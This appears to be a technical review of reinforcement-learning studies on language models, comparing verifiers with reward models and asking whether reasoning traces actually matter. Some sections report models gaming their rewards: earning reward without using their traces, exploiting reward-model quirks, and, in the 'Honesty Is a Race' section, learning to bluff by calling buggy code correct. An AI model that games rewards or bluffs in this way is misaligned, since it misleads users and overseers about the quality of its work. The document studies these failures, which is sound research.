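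The order of the runs is more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores. After ten of the fifteen passes, the chat run had an AlpacaEval score of 45.1 and the web run with a reward model had 41.8. Over the last five passes, that gap grew from 3 points to 13. When Yin and colleagues repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models, it finished at about 54 instead of 61. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses, the chat run's lead over the mathematics run with a verifier shrank from 31 points to 13. But the chat run stayed well ahead of both verifier runs in all these checks. It was also well ahead with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, scoring 63.6 against 35.6 for the mathematics run with a verifier.

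### What the base model learned

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Some of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers, which helps on almost any test, rather than from transferring skills it learned in mathematics. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's responses hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3% after this training.

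The programming scores suggest something similar. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the same run went from 58.5% before training to 7.3% after one pass and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues say the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each run learns the response format, which is far more plausible than the model forgetting how to program and then relearning it.

On MATH500, by contrast, they argue that better formatting can't explain the eight-point gain, because only 1.8% of the base model's responses had sound reasoning and a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. However, the paper counts a response as a reasoning error if it repeats the same few characters or just restates the problem, so some of the improvement in "reasoning" may come from fewer such responses.

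The pass@k results are also mixed. Over the three AIME exams from 2024 to 2026, the base model solved 33.3% of the 90 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 38.9% for the mathematics run with a verifier and 36.7% for the chat run. The 2026 exam took place after Qwen3's release, so the base model can't have seen its problems in training. On that exam, the base model solved 11 of the 30 problems, more than the mathematics run (9) or the chat run (8). With so few problems, these results are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that either reward taught the model to solve new kinds of problem.

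### Better responses without traces

None of these models wrote a separate reasoning trace. Any reasoning they wrote out was part of the response, so the reward model scored it along with the answer, whereas RLMT hides the trace from the reward model. Training also capped responses at 3,072 tokens. The comparison therefore measures response quality, and must use high benchmark scores as a proxy for deliberation.

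The mathematics and web prompts also included an instruction to reason step by step, but the chat prompts did not. Changing the prompts therefore also changed whether the model practised writing out its working. Every model was instructed to reason step by step on the MATH500 test, so the chat-trained model may have relied on a habit the base model already had.

Response length is the study's closest measure of deliberation. On MATH500, the trained models' median response lengths ranged from 433 to 557 tokens, compared with 466 for the base model. The verifier improved accuracy without lengthening the working, unlike in R1-Zero. The token limit is unlikely to be the reason, since typical responses were far below it. The reason may instead be that the run had only 60 rounds of sampling, or that this version of PPO weights every token equally and so lacks GRPO's accidental incentive for longer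 wrong answers.

On AlpacaEval, both the scorer and the prompts affected response length. The median response was 668 tokens for the base model and about 440 for the two verifier runs. With the reward model, the median was 400 tokens after training on mathematics prompts, 528 after web prompts and 729 after chat prompts. The longer responses aren't evidence of more reasoning, since they may just contain more content, such as a longer list of hotels. Length doesn't explain the higher scores either, because the chat run still led the mathematics run with a verifier by 77.0 to 62.8 on the version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting.

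Testing whether verifiers encourage deliberation more than reward models do would require repeating these runs with a trace that can be removed and checking whether the responses depend on it.

### Rewards that carry no information

Another possible explanation for the near-equal MATH500 scores is that Qwen models improve at mathematics under almost any reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual check for correctness with progressively worse ones.

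| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

When a coin flip decided the reward, a wrong response was as likely to earn it as a correct one, so on average the advantages favoured neither. However, Shao and colleagues noticed that the model already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with even a spurious reward raised the share of answers containing code to about 90%.

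This can explain only part of the 21-point increase. If both accuracies had stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% would have added 0.25 × (60.9 − 28.0), or about 8 points, so something else in the model's answers must also have improved.

The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at the ICML conference in 2026 points to GRPO's limit on each update as the reason random rewards can strengthen a habit. The limit is relative to a token's current probability. If it is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6% before the limit applies, while a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. Over many updates, whatever the model already tended to write becomes more frequent. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards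 under such a limit mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

Other researchers suspect that the models had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised answers that training reactivates. One result from Shao and colleagues fits this explanation. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the correct reward had a clear advantage and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat the scores a base model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt, and the gains look smaller when measured from those scores.

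Spurious rewards rarely helped models from other families. Llama and OLMo models mostly performed about the same or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward was based on the correct answers. Shao and colleagues therefore advise testing new rewards on more than one family of models.

Yin and colleagues used Qwen3, which Shao and colleagues did not test, and PPO instead of GRPO. They did not train with a random reward, so it's unclear how much of the eight-point gain on MATH500 depended on the reward's content. Four runs in their appendix, which start from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, provide a useful check.

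| Prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Web | verifier | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat | reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

The reward model again matched the verifier on mathematics, but the verifier gained only 3.2 points, or 16 problems out of 500. The Llama results therefore don't confirm that a reward model can replace a verifier for teaching mathematics, only that a short run did little with either. The evidence on open-ended requests is much stronger. Verifiers barely changed the chat scores, while the reward model raised them with both kinds of prompt, and more with chat prompts.

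Bhaskar and colleagues also found that chat-only training did little for mathematics in models that could already present an answer properly. After the warm start, RLMT raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.4, so the small gain isn't specific to Llama. The direct versions gained 5.8 and 4.2 points. One run showed a large increase, from 28.8 to 50.6, in the direct version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But that model had scored 45.2 before the warm start, so three quarters of the increase only made up for what the warm start had lost. Yin and colleagues' Qwen3 gained 7.6 points from chat prompts without a warm start, and some of that gain probably also came from learning to present answers properly.

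### Earlier studies of transfer from mathematics

Two 2025 studies examined how far training on mathematics carries over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics questions. One version learned by GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. The other imitated reasoning traces and answers from a larger Qwen3 model, after the researchers had removed those with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of four benchmarks each.

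| Benchmarks | Base model | After imitation | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

The gains from both methods carried over to other reasoning tasks. Two thirds of the RLVR gain there came from one planning benchmark, on which the base model scored 10.7%, so better formatting may again have contributed. The methods differed most on the last group, where scores fell sharply after imitation but not after RLVR. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern across more than twenty published models.

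Huan and colleagues asked both versions to write a resignation email and counted the tokens in each output that the base model would have ranked differently. There were 14 for the RLVR version and 158 for the imitating version, including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "check", which are typical of a mathematics trace but hardly needed in an email. On IFEval, the imitating version followed instructions correctly 42.3% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the base model. These results are a reason to distinguish how a model was trained from what it was trained on. This distinction matters for the RLMT comparison, where most of the mathematics-trained models that did poorly on chat had learned by imitation.

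*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of training on mathematics, each with its own data. For some of them, it reports response length as well as accuracy. For reinforcement learning, it tests Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained with rule-based rewards. LogiQA contains logic questions about short texts, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

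| Model | MATH | LogiQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.5 (1,291) | 26.6 (673) | 44.4 (794) |
| The same after RLVR | 81.5 (535) | 35.3 (1,277) | 48.5 (1,124) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.2 (622) | 54.8 (531) | 53.0 (469) |
| The same after RLVR | 85.0 (635) | 63.9 (536) | 53.0 (819) |

Training on mathematics cut the length of the smaller model's mathematics answers by more than half and nearly doubled the length of its logic answers, and both became more accurate. The larger model's science answers became 75% longer but no more accurate. Its logic answers improved greatly without getting longer. Training on mathematics can apparently lengthen reasoning in other subjects, but the change in length does not reliably predict whether accuracy improves there.

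Another experiment in the paper tested the effect of the training examples' length. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 65.4% on LogiQA. Training it to imitate a thousand worked solutions with long traces, mostly in mathematics, raised its score to 73.9%. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to about 419 tokens each, and a model trained on these scored 59.6%, below the original model's score. Because both sets of solutions answered the same questions, the long traces account for the difference between the two trained models.

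Every test question in both studies had a set answer or a rule to check it, and neither study included an open-ended task. The studies show that practice on mathematics can help with logic and science, but it could still do little for open-ended tasks such as meal plans. Prompts also matter within verifiable tasks. Pang and Wang kept the same verifier but changed how their model reasoned on harder problems by adding different functions to the training set.

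### Using both rewards on one model

Yin and colleagues note that full training pipelines for large assistants often combine the two rewards, and cite DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They also tested small versions of such a pipeline, either mixing mathematics and chat prompts in equal parts or training on one after the other.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for everything | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
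| Mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then web with verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The mixed runs kept the gains in mathematics and most of those in chat. Using a verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. If the algorithm treated all scores alike, chat responses would dominate the updates, because a verifier gives 0 or 1 while reward-model scores can differ by ten points or more. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two scales closer together. That divisor affects how much each half of the training counts, and they tried no other value. GRPO partly avoids the problem by rescaling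 the scores within each group.

Training in sequence gave the highest MATH500 score, 83.2, when mathematics came first. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat run's AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while training on web questions after chat lowered it only slightly. These sequential runs had two full stages, so they received twice as much training as the others. A fair comparison would need a single-reward run of the same length, and the study doesn't include one.

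DeepSeek also put the preference reward last when it trained R1. After a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and a large round of imitation, it trained the model for another 1,700 steps. It used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout, but added general requests and preference rewards only for the final 400 steps, to limit exploitation of the reward model. R1's AlpacaEval score rose by about 25 points in this last stage while its mathematics scores changed little, as we would expect from Yin and colleagues' results. But because DeepSeek added the general requests and the preference rewards together, we can't tell how much each contributed to R1's improvement.

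## How a model can earn the reward without useful reasoning

In most of the experiments described so far, the scorer graded only the final response. A model can then raise its score either by reasoning better or by writing better responses without improving its reasoning. Training improves the reasoning only if responses written after good reasoning score reliably higher than those written without it.

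### A small difference in a noisy score

Suppose a model writes eight replies to the request for a week of dinners, four directly and four after careful planning. On average, the reward model gives a polished direct reply 6.0 and a well-planned one 6.1, and the scores for each kind have a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula from the bat-and-ball example, the average advantage of the planned replies is

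0.5 × (6.1 − 6.0) / 0.5 = 0.1

Random variation can easily outweigh an advantage this small. The difference between the average scores of two sets of four replies has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.35. The planned replies therefore score lower than the direct ones in about 39% of groups, and in those groups the update makes planning less likely.

A hard sum gives a much clearer signal. Suppose the model gets it right 60% of the time with written steps and 5% of the time without them. In a group with four responses of each kind, the average advantage of writing the steps is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.47, or 0.59. The direct answers do better in fewer than 1% of such groups.

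A difference of 0.1 adds up eventually. Over fifty groups, the planned dinners would score higher overall about 98% of the time. In the meantime, training also reinforces anything else that raises the score. If tidy headings add half a point, they are reinforced several times as strongly as planning, and the model doesn't need a plan to write them. The same arithmetic applies when every reply has a trace and the comparison is between careful and careless plans.

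Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, measured how large this noise is. For each question, a model wrote eight traces and then eight answers from each trace. On MATH problems, answers from the same trace were nearly always all correct or all incorrect. On average, only 4.7% went against the majority for their trace.

Their general questions came from ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions from many fields, and ArmoRM scored the answers. They calculated the average score for each trace, then divided the spread of those averages by the spread of scores among answers that followed the same trace. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, this ratio was most often about 0.65. The ratio would be about 0.35 even if the traces had no influence, because each average comes from eight noisy scores and the averages differ by chance. After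 allowing for that, the choice of trace explains a little under a quarter of the variation in scores.

Liu and colleagues, who added a reward for good traces, found something similar with a different method. GPT-4o graded traces and responses separately, and the two grades had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50, so each explains a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the other.

The MATH figure probably exaggerates the contrast, because a model that always or never solves a problem will give consistent results whatever its traces contain.

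### Passing traces to other models

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trace is useful to models other than the one that wrote it, using a method they call Cross-Generation evaluation. One model writes a trace for a question, and other models of varying ability answer the question with that trace as input. If the trace contains useful reasoning, their answers should improve. A model's own response isn't enough to show that its trace was useful, because a model that writes well may produce a good response even after a poor plan.

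Traces helped much less on general questions than on tasks with checkable answers. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR doesn't by itself teach a model to think usefully about general questions. Part of the gap may come from the form of the answers. A mathematics trace usually reaches the answer, so the model that receives it has little left to do, whereas a model that receives a trace about the rights of an accused person still has to write a whole response.

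Training directly on general questions improved the traces less than RLVR on verifiable tasks did. Li and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut. They argue that it needs a sound chain of steps to earn any reward on a mathematics problem, but can earn a high reward on a general question by improving the style and structure of its answer. Since the score on a general question depends only loosely on the trace, improving the answer is the easier way to raise it.

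### Training the trace first

Their remedy is START, short for Separated Thinking And Response Training. In its first phase, the reward still comes from the final answer, but the algorithm adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the trace. This is meant to ensure that the model can improve its score only by writing traces that lead to better answers. In the second phase, which began after about 600 steps in the main run, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in both the trace and the answer, as usual.

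Li and colleagues measured how much training had improved the reasoning traces by having the model as it was before this training write answers from them. The table shows average ArmoRM scores on held-out ExpertQA questions. GRPO-MA is a variant of GRPO that samples several answers for each trace and scores the trace by the answers' average score.

| Training | Trained trace, untrained answers | Trained trace and answers |
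|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1842 | 0.1842 |
| GRPO | 0.1849 | 0.2182 |
| GRPO-MA | 0.1859 | 0.2140 |
| GRPO with START | 0.1876 | 0.2201 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the full score by 0.0340, but its traces alone raised the untrained model's score by only 0.0007, or 2% of that. This is the best evidence for the shortcut hypothesis. START's traces added 0.0034, five times as much, which is still only a tenth of START's total improvement. (An untrained model may not know how to use a trained trace, so these shares could be somewhat low.)

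In direct comparisons, answers based on START's traces beat answers based on GRPO's 68% of the time. When the complete models were compared, START won 59% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 157 questions. If so, a split at least as uneven as 59 to 41 would occur by chance about one time in forty. START also won 65% of comparisons when Li and colleagues replaced GRPO with a later algorithm, DAPO, and 61% when they switched to UltraFeedback prompts for training.

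Noise is probably not the whole problem. GRPO-MA reduces it by averaging several answers per trace, but this improved the traces only slightly and left the complete model with a lower score than plain GRPO. Li and colleagues point out that GRPO-MA still trained the answers at the same time as the traces. It also had to divide a budget of six samples into two traces with three answers each, so it compared very few traces.

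START only partly separates the trace from the answer, because the same network writes both and any update aimed at one also changes the other. After the first phase, Li and colleagues gave the trained model traces from the untrained one, and it scored 0.0055 higher than the untrained model. When the untrained model was given the trained model's new traces, its score rose by 0.0046. The trained model's answering had therefore improved at least as much as its thinking, even though training excluded the answer tokens.

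Training with START visibly changed the traces. For a question about the fundamental rights of the accused, the starting model's trace was an attempt to organise a list. After START, the trace included a guess that the user might be a student or someone interested in law, and a plan to support each right with a legal framework. A language model found guesses about the user in 90% of START's traces, compared with 55% of GRPO's, and plans for the answer's structure or style in 92%, compared with 61%. The second criterion was lenient, since a note that the answer should be "comprehensive" or "clear" was enough for a trace to qualify.

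### How this fits with the gains from RLMT

In Bhaskar and colleagues' study, models with traces beat their direct counterparts on chat in all six pairs. That study compared final responses written with and without a trace, whereas Li and colleagues compared traces from before and after training. Both results can hold, because a trace can help a response even if reinforcement learning has hardly improved the trace.

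Two of the RLMT pairs, those with warm-started base models, fit this reading well because the lead came from imitating Gemini and then shrank. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't fit, because most of its lead appeared during reinforcement learning. It must have learned either to write better plans or to use them better, but we can't tell which from grades of the final response. Giving its new traces to the earlier version of the model would help answer this, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not try it.

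The weaker reward model in Li and colleagues' study probably isn't a sufficient explanation. When Bhaskar and colleagues also trained with ArmoRM, the lead of the version with traces grew from 4.4 to 6.0 points. The starting models may matter more. Qwen3-1.7B could already reason at length before the experiment, whereas the models in the RLMT study had little or no practice at planning a response and so had more to learn.

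### Correct answers with unused traces

Exact verifiers also permit shortcuts. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can score. They measured each copy's traces before and after training.

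Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), applies the idea of changing the trace to see whether the answer changes. They cut a trace off after each token in turn, make the model answer at once, and record how probable its original answer is at that point. If p_k is this probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

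JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with base-2 logarithms is 0 when two probabilities are equal and 1 when they are as different as possible. Suppose "5 cents" has a probability of 90% after a full trace about the bat and ball. If its probability was already 88% at every earlier point, CIR is below 0.001, because the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote anything. If its probability was 10% throughout the first half of the trace and 90% from then on, CIR is about 0.27. But CIR will also be low if the model finds the answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it, even if the early steps were essential.

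The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can tell what answer the trace leads to without seeing the question. GPT-4o-mini reads the trace with the final answer deleted, once with the question and once without, and infers the answer each time. SR is the share of traces for which it gives the same answer both times.

CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. In one task, the model has to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers, such as mirroring and cropping. Accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a vague plan that never showed the intermediate grids. In futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's trace ended up containing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

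Yu and colleagues then trained the model on the same tasks to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces was on average 5 points less accurate than the direct one, so those tasks evidently didn't require traces. On the other tasks, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than CIR alone because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a trace cut off partway.

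The same training had the opposite effect on harder mathematics. On the most difficult level of MATH, it raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the puzzles, too, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but most tasks ended with low scores in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

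### Influential traces can still be wrong

A model's answer can depend on its trace even when the reasoning in the trace is wrong. Yu and colleagues show a MATH problem that asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A verifier gives this response full reward. The trace would probably also score well on SR, since GPT-4o-mini could get the same number from the false geometry.

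*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether its derivation is valid. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes the same problem in an image task, where a model has to draw a box around the object a request refers to. The usual reward compares the box with the correct one, so two responses with the same box earn the same reward even if one trace describes a different object.

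Other tests find that traces do influence answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) took 128 questions and replaced each trace with traces of similar length that the model had written for other questions. The original answer became less probable in every model tested. This shows that the models use the content of their traces and don't only gain extra computing time from them. It doesn't show that they need the traces, because a trace about another problem may mislead a model that could have answered without one.

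A model can also settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the trace began. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifier had found changed the answer often enough to show that the direction helped determine it. When this made the model answer wrongly, some traces supplied false premises for the wrong answer, and others gave premises that didn't imply it. People in Wason and Evans' follow-up experiment similarly gave reasons for wrong answers.

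### Two ways to make a model use its trace

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies on tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero. The first was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate example reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. The model was not trained to imitate the final answers. Without examples, CIR on eight such tasks ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy near 30%. After 64 examples, CIR ended around 0.4 and SR around 0.65. With larger sets of examples, accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%. Written steps could evidently help on these tasks, but the model rarely produced steps good enough for GRPO to reinforce.

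The second remedy needs no examples and adds CIR or SR to the usual reward, so a response earns more if its answer depends on the trace or if another model can follow the trace. Rewarding one of the two generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model might earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its trace, but SR still rose when the researchers removed such restatements before measuring SR.

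The extra reasoning did not improve accuracy on these puzzles, and the ordinary reward had given the model no incentive to produce it. The bonus is still valuable to someone who wants to inspect the model's reasoning.

### When a verifier pays for a bluff

A verifier may be able to check only some of the answers it rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that have to say whether a Python function is correct. If a model calls the function buggy and gives an input on which it fails, a program can confirm the bug by running the function on that input, but no finite set of tests can generally prove that a function is correct. One function in the study should return the nth term of an arithmetic sequence but contains n − 2 where it needs n − 1. On the input (1, 5, 2), it returns 7 instead of 9.

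In their reward, "correct" always pays b, and "buggy" pays r if the counterexample works. Calling a buggy function correct is therefore a bluff with a guaranteed payment. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. With p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, the attempt earns 0.7 and the bluff 0.8, so GRPO favours bluffing. Raising r to 1.5 increases the value of the attempt to 1.05 and reverses the preference. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that honesty will survive when

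pr / b > 1

They tested this on two code models, on school mathematics where the model could answer "I don't know", and on Datalog, a simple logic language in which the model had to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest answers. The prediction used only the success rate before training, with no constants fitted to the results.

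At ratios below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. At 0.95, all four runs of one Datalog model drifted towards bluffing at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. Practice had raised the success rate of the model's attempts from 77% to about 86%, so honesty came to earn more reward than bluffing while the model was still making attempts. In a control, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start. Better attempts then earned no extra reward, and all four runs collapsed.

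Increasing the reward for honest answers helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models found most of the bugs, but after 100 steps they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Starting with a higher reward and reducing it later was safer. On harder Datalog problems, three runs with this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, while three given the lower reward from the start ended 20% to 47% honest.

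In the collapsed Datalog models, a classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still separate conclusions that followed from those that didn't, so the models had not simply lost the ability to tell the cases apart. In the code and Datalog experiments, the models usually stated their verdict before giving the proof or counterexample, so the study concerns whether training preserves checkable work, not whether a trace improves the answer. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, many of the results near the threshold come from single runs, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately built the unchecked credit into the reward.

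### Whether the type of reward makes the difference

The shortcut hypothesis is about reward models, but the ReasoningGym results show that models can also take shortcuts when the reward comes from an exact verifier. All 40 puzzles had one, and the reasoning traces still became irrelevant where the model could learn the task without them. GRPO treats a score the same way whether it comes from a program or a reward model. In both cases, useful reasoning steps become more common if they reliably earn more reward than the easiest alternative.

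The type of reward affects how much reasoning can raise a model's score. An exact verifier usually gives a wrong answer no reward, so reasoning can raise the score a lot on a task that the model can't do without intermediate steps. A reward model may give a fluent reply most of the available score whether or not the model planned it. Many everyday requests also have a reasonable direct answer, which further reduces the benefit of reasoning.

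A more fundamental difference is whether a model that takes a shortcut still does the task. A model that transforms a grid correctly without using its trace has done it, but a model that learns to add a word the reward model overrates, as in the experiment with "absolutely", gets a higher score for a response that is no better. Exact verifiers protect against this only for what they check, and the bluffing models exploited a reward for something the verifier had not checked.

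These studies don't include an open-ended task that a model can hardly do well without planning. Such a task would best separate the effect of the type of reward from the effect of needing steps. One example might be a seating plan for a hundred wedding guests that keeps quarreling relatives apart. The reward could strongly encourage planning if the reward model detected every pair of quarreling relatives at the same table, but it would give almost no encouragement if it depended only on whether the plan looked complete.

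## Replacing the missing answer check on open-ended tasks

START keeps the reward model and at first trains only the reasoning trace. Other researchers look for a stricter score. Some turn the request into a question with a known answer, some compare the response with an existing reference text, and some have a judge check the response against a list of criteria.

Suppose a model has to write a letter of complaint for a customer whose new washing machine leaked and damaged the kitchen floor. The shop has offered a repair, but the customer wants a refund and the cost of the floor. A model that writes without planning might describe the damage, thank the shop for offering a repair, and add that a refund would also be welcome. The shop could then send a repairer instead of paying. A model that plans first might work out that the letter needs to refuse the repair, give a reason, and name a sum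 and a date. Someone skimming the two letters might think they were equally good.

### Choosing between two responses

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, train a model to choose between two responses instead of writing its own, so no open-ended answer has to be scored. The model sees a request and the two responses in random order, writes a trace, and then picks A or B. As in ordinary RLVR, a rule sets the reward, which is 1 if the model picks the response that a preference dataset marks as better and 0 otherwise. They made about 20,000 of these questions and discarded any that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

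A model that guesses is right half the time, so reasoning can raise its success rate by at most 50 percentage points. But the model can't earn reward through style, because the answer is a single character. The remaining weakness is bias in the labels. If the people or models who labelled the pairs tended to prefer longer letters, the verifier rewards the model for spotting the longer one.

Training on these questions alone made the model's responses very short, so Zhang and colleagues added ordinary RLHF on 5% of a set of general prompts, with its reward weighted at 0.1. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following. The first two models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, while the third answers directly.

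| Starting model | Before training | RLHF | Multiple choice with some RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The benchmarks use different scales, and nearly half of the 3.3-point lead in the first row comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. When both methods used the same requests, the lead was 1.75 points. The extra preference labels alone don't explain the result, since DPO on the same pairs reached only 33.8. In the model that answers directly, the multiple-choice version scored lower than RLHF on AlpacaEval (45.5 against 48.3). Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs strong reasoning skills before this training helps much.

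Practice at comparing letters helps a model write them, which is a little surprising. Judging a letter involves some of the same considerations as planning one, such as whether it answers the shop's offer, but the model never has to think of them before a letter exists. A language model used to count distinct reasoning steps found more per thousand words after this training, though we can't tell from the count whether the responses depended on those steps.

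*Writing-Zero* (2025) leaves the writing task unchanged and scores responses by comparing them. A judge model critiques two responses according to principles of good writing and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The algorithm samples several responses to a request and uses one as a temporary reference for the others, so nobody has to supply a reference answer. The paper reports steady improvement and much better resistance to reward hacking than with a reward model that scores each response alone. *RRC* also found an advantage in ranking responses against one another.

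Nobody checks the judge's opinion against anything, so *Writing-Zero* overstates the case when it describes these scores as verifiable. If every sampled letter accepts the repair instead of turning it down, a letter can still beat the temporary reference.

### Keywords and style checks

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take their checks from reference responses. For each request, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a response should cover and picks out keywords for each point. The keywords together make up about 15% of the reference. GPT-4o-mini also writes short programs that check style features such as length and formatting. The reward during training is the average of a content score and a style score, and computing it doesn't require a reward model.

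The content score depends on which keywords appear and in what order. For each key point,

content score = length of the longest shared keyword sequence / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the reference letter says, "I do not accept a repair and ask for a refund and the cost of the floor." Its keywords might be "repair", "refund" and "floor". The unplanned letter thanks the shop for offering a repair, says a refund would be welcome, and mentions the floor. It scores 3/3 for this point because it contains all three keywords in the same order, even though it doesn't refuse the repair. A letter that refuses the repair would score only 2/3 if it mentioned the refund first.

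Jiang and colleagues compared this reward with several others on the same 10,000 requests. The table gives averages over five chat and instruction benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 base models.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Similarity to the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
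| Checklist judged by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model (Skywork V2) | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |

Random rewards had very little effect, unlike on Qwen's mathematics scores, so the other gains probably depend on what the rewards measured. The advantage over the reward model is narrower than the averages suggest, because about three quarters of it comes from the two benchmarks that test whether a model follows precise instructions. Programs that check length and format train much the same skill. The lead on AlpacaEval was about one point.

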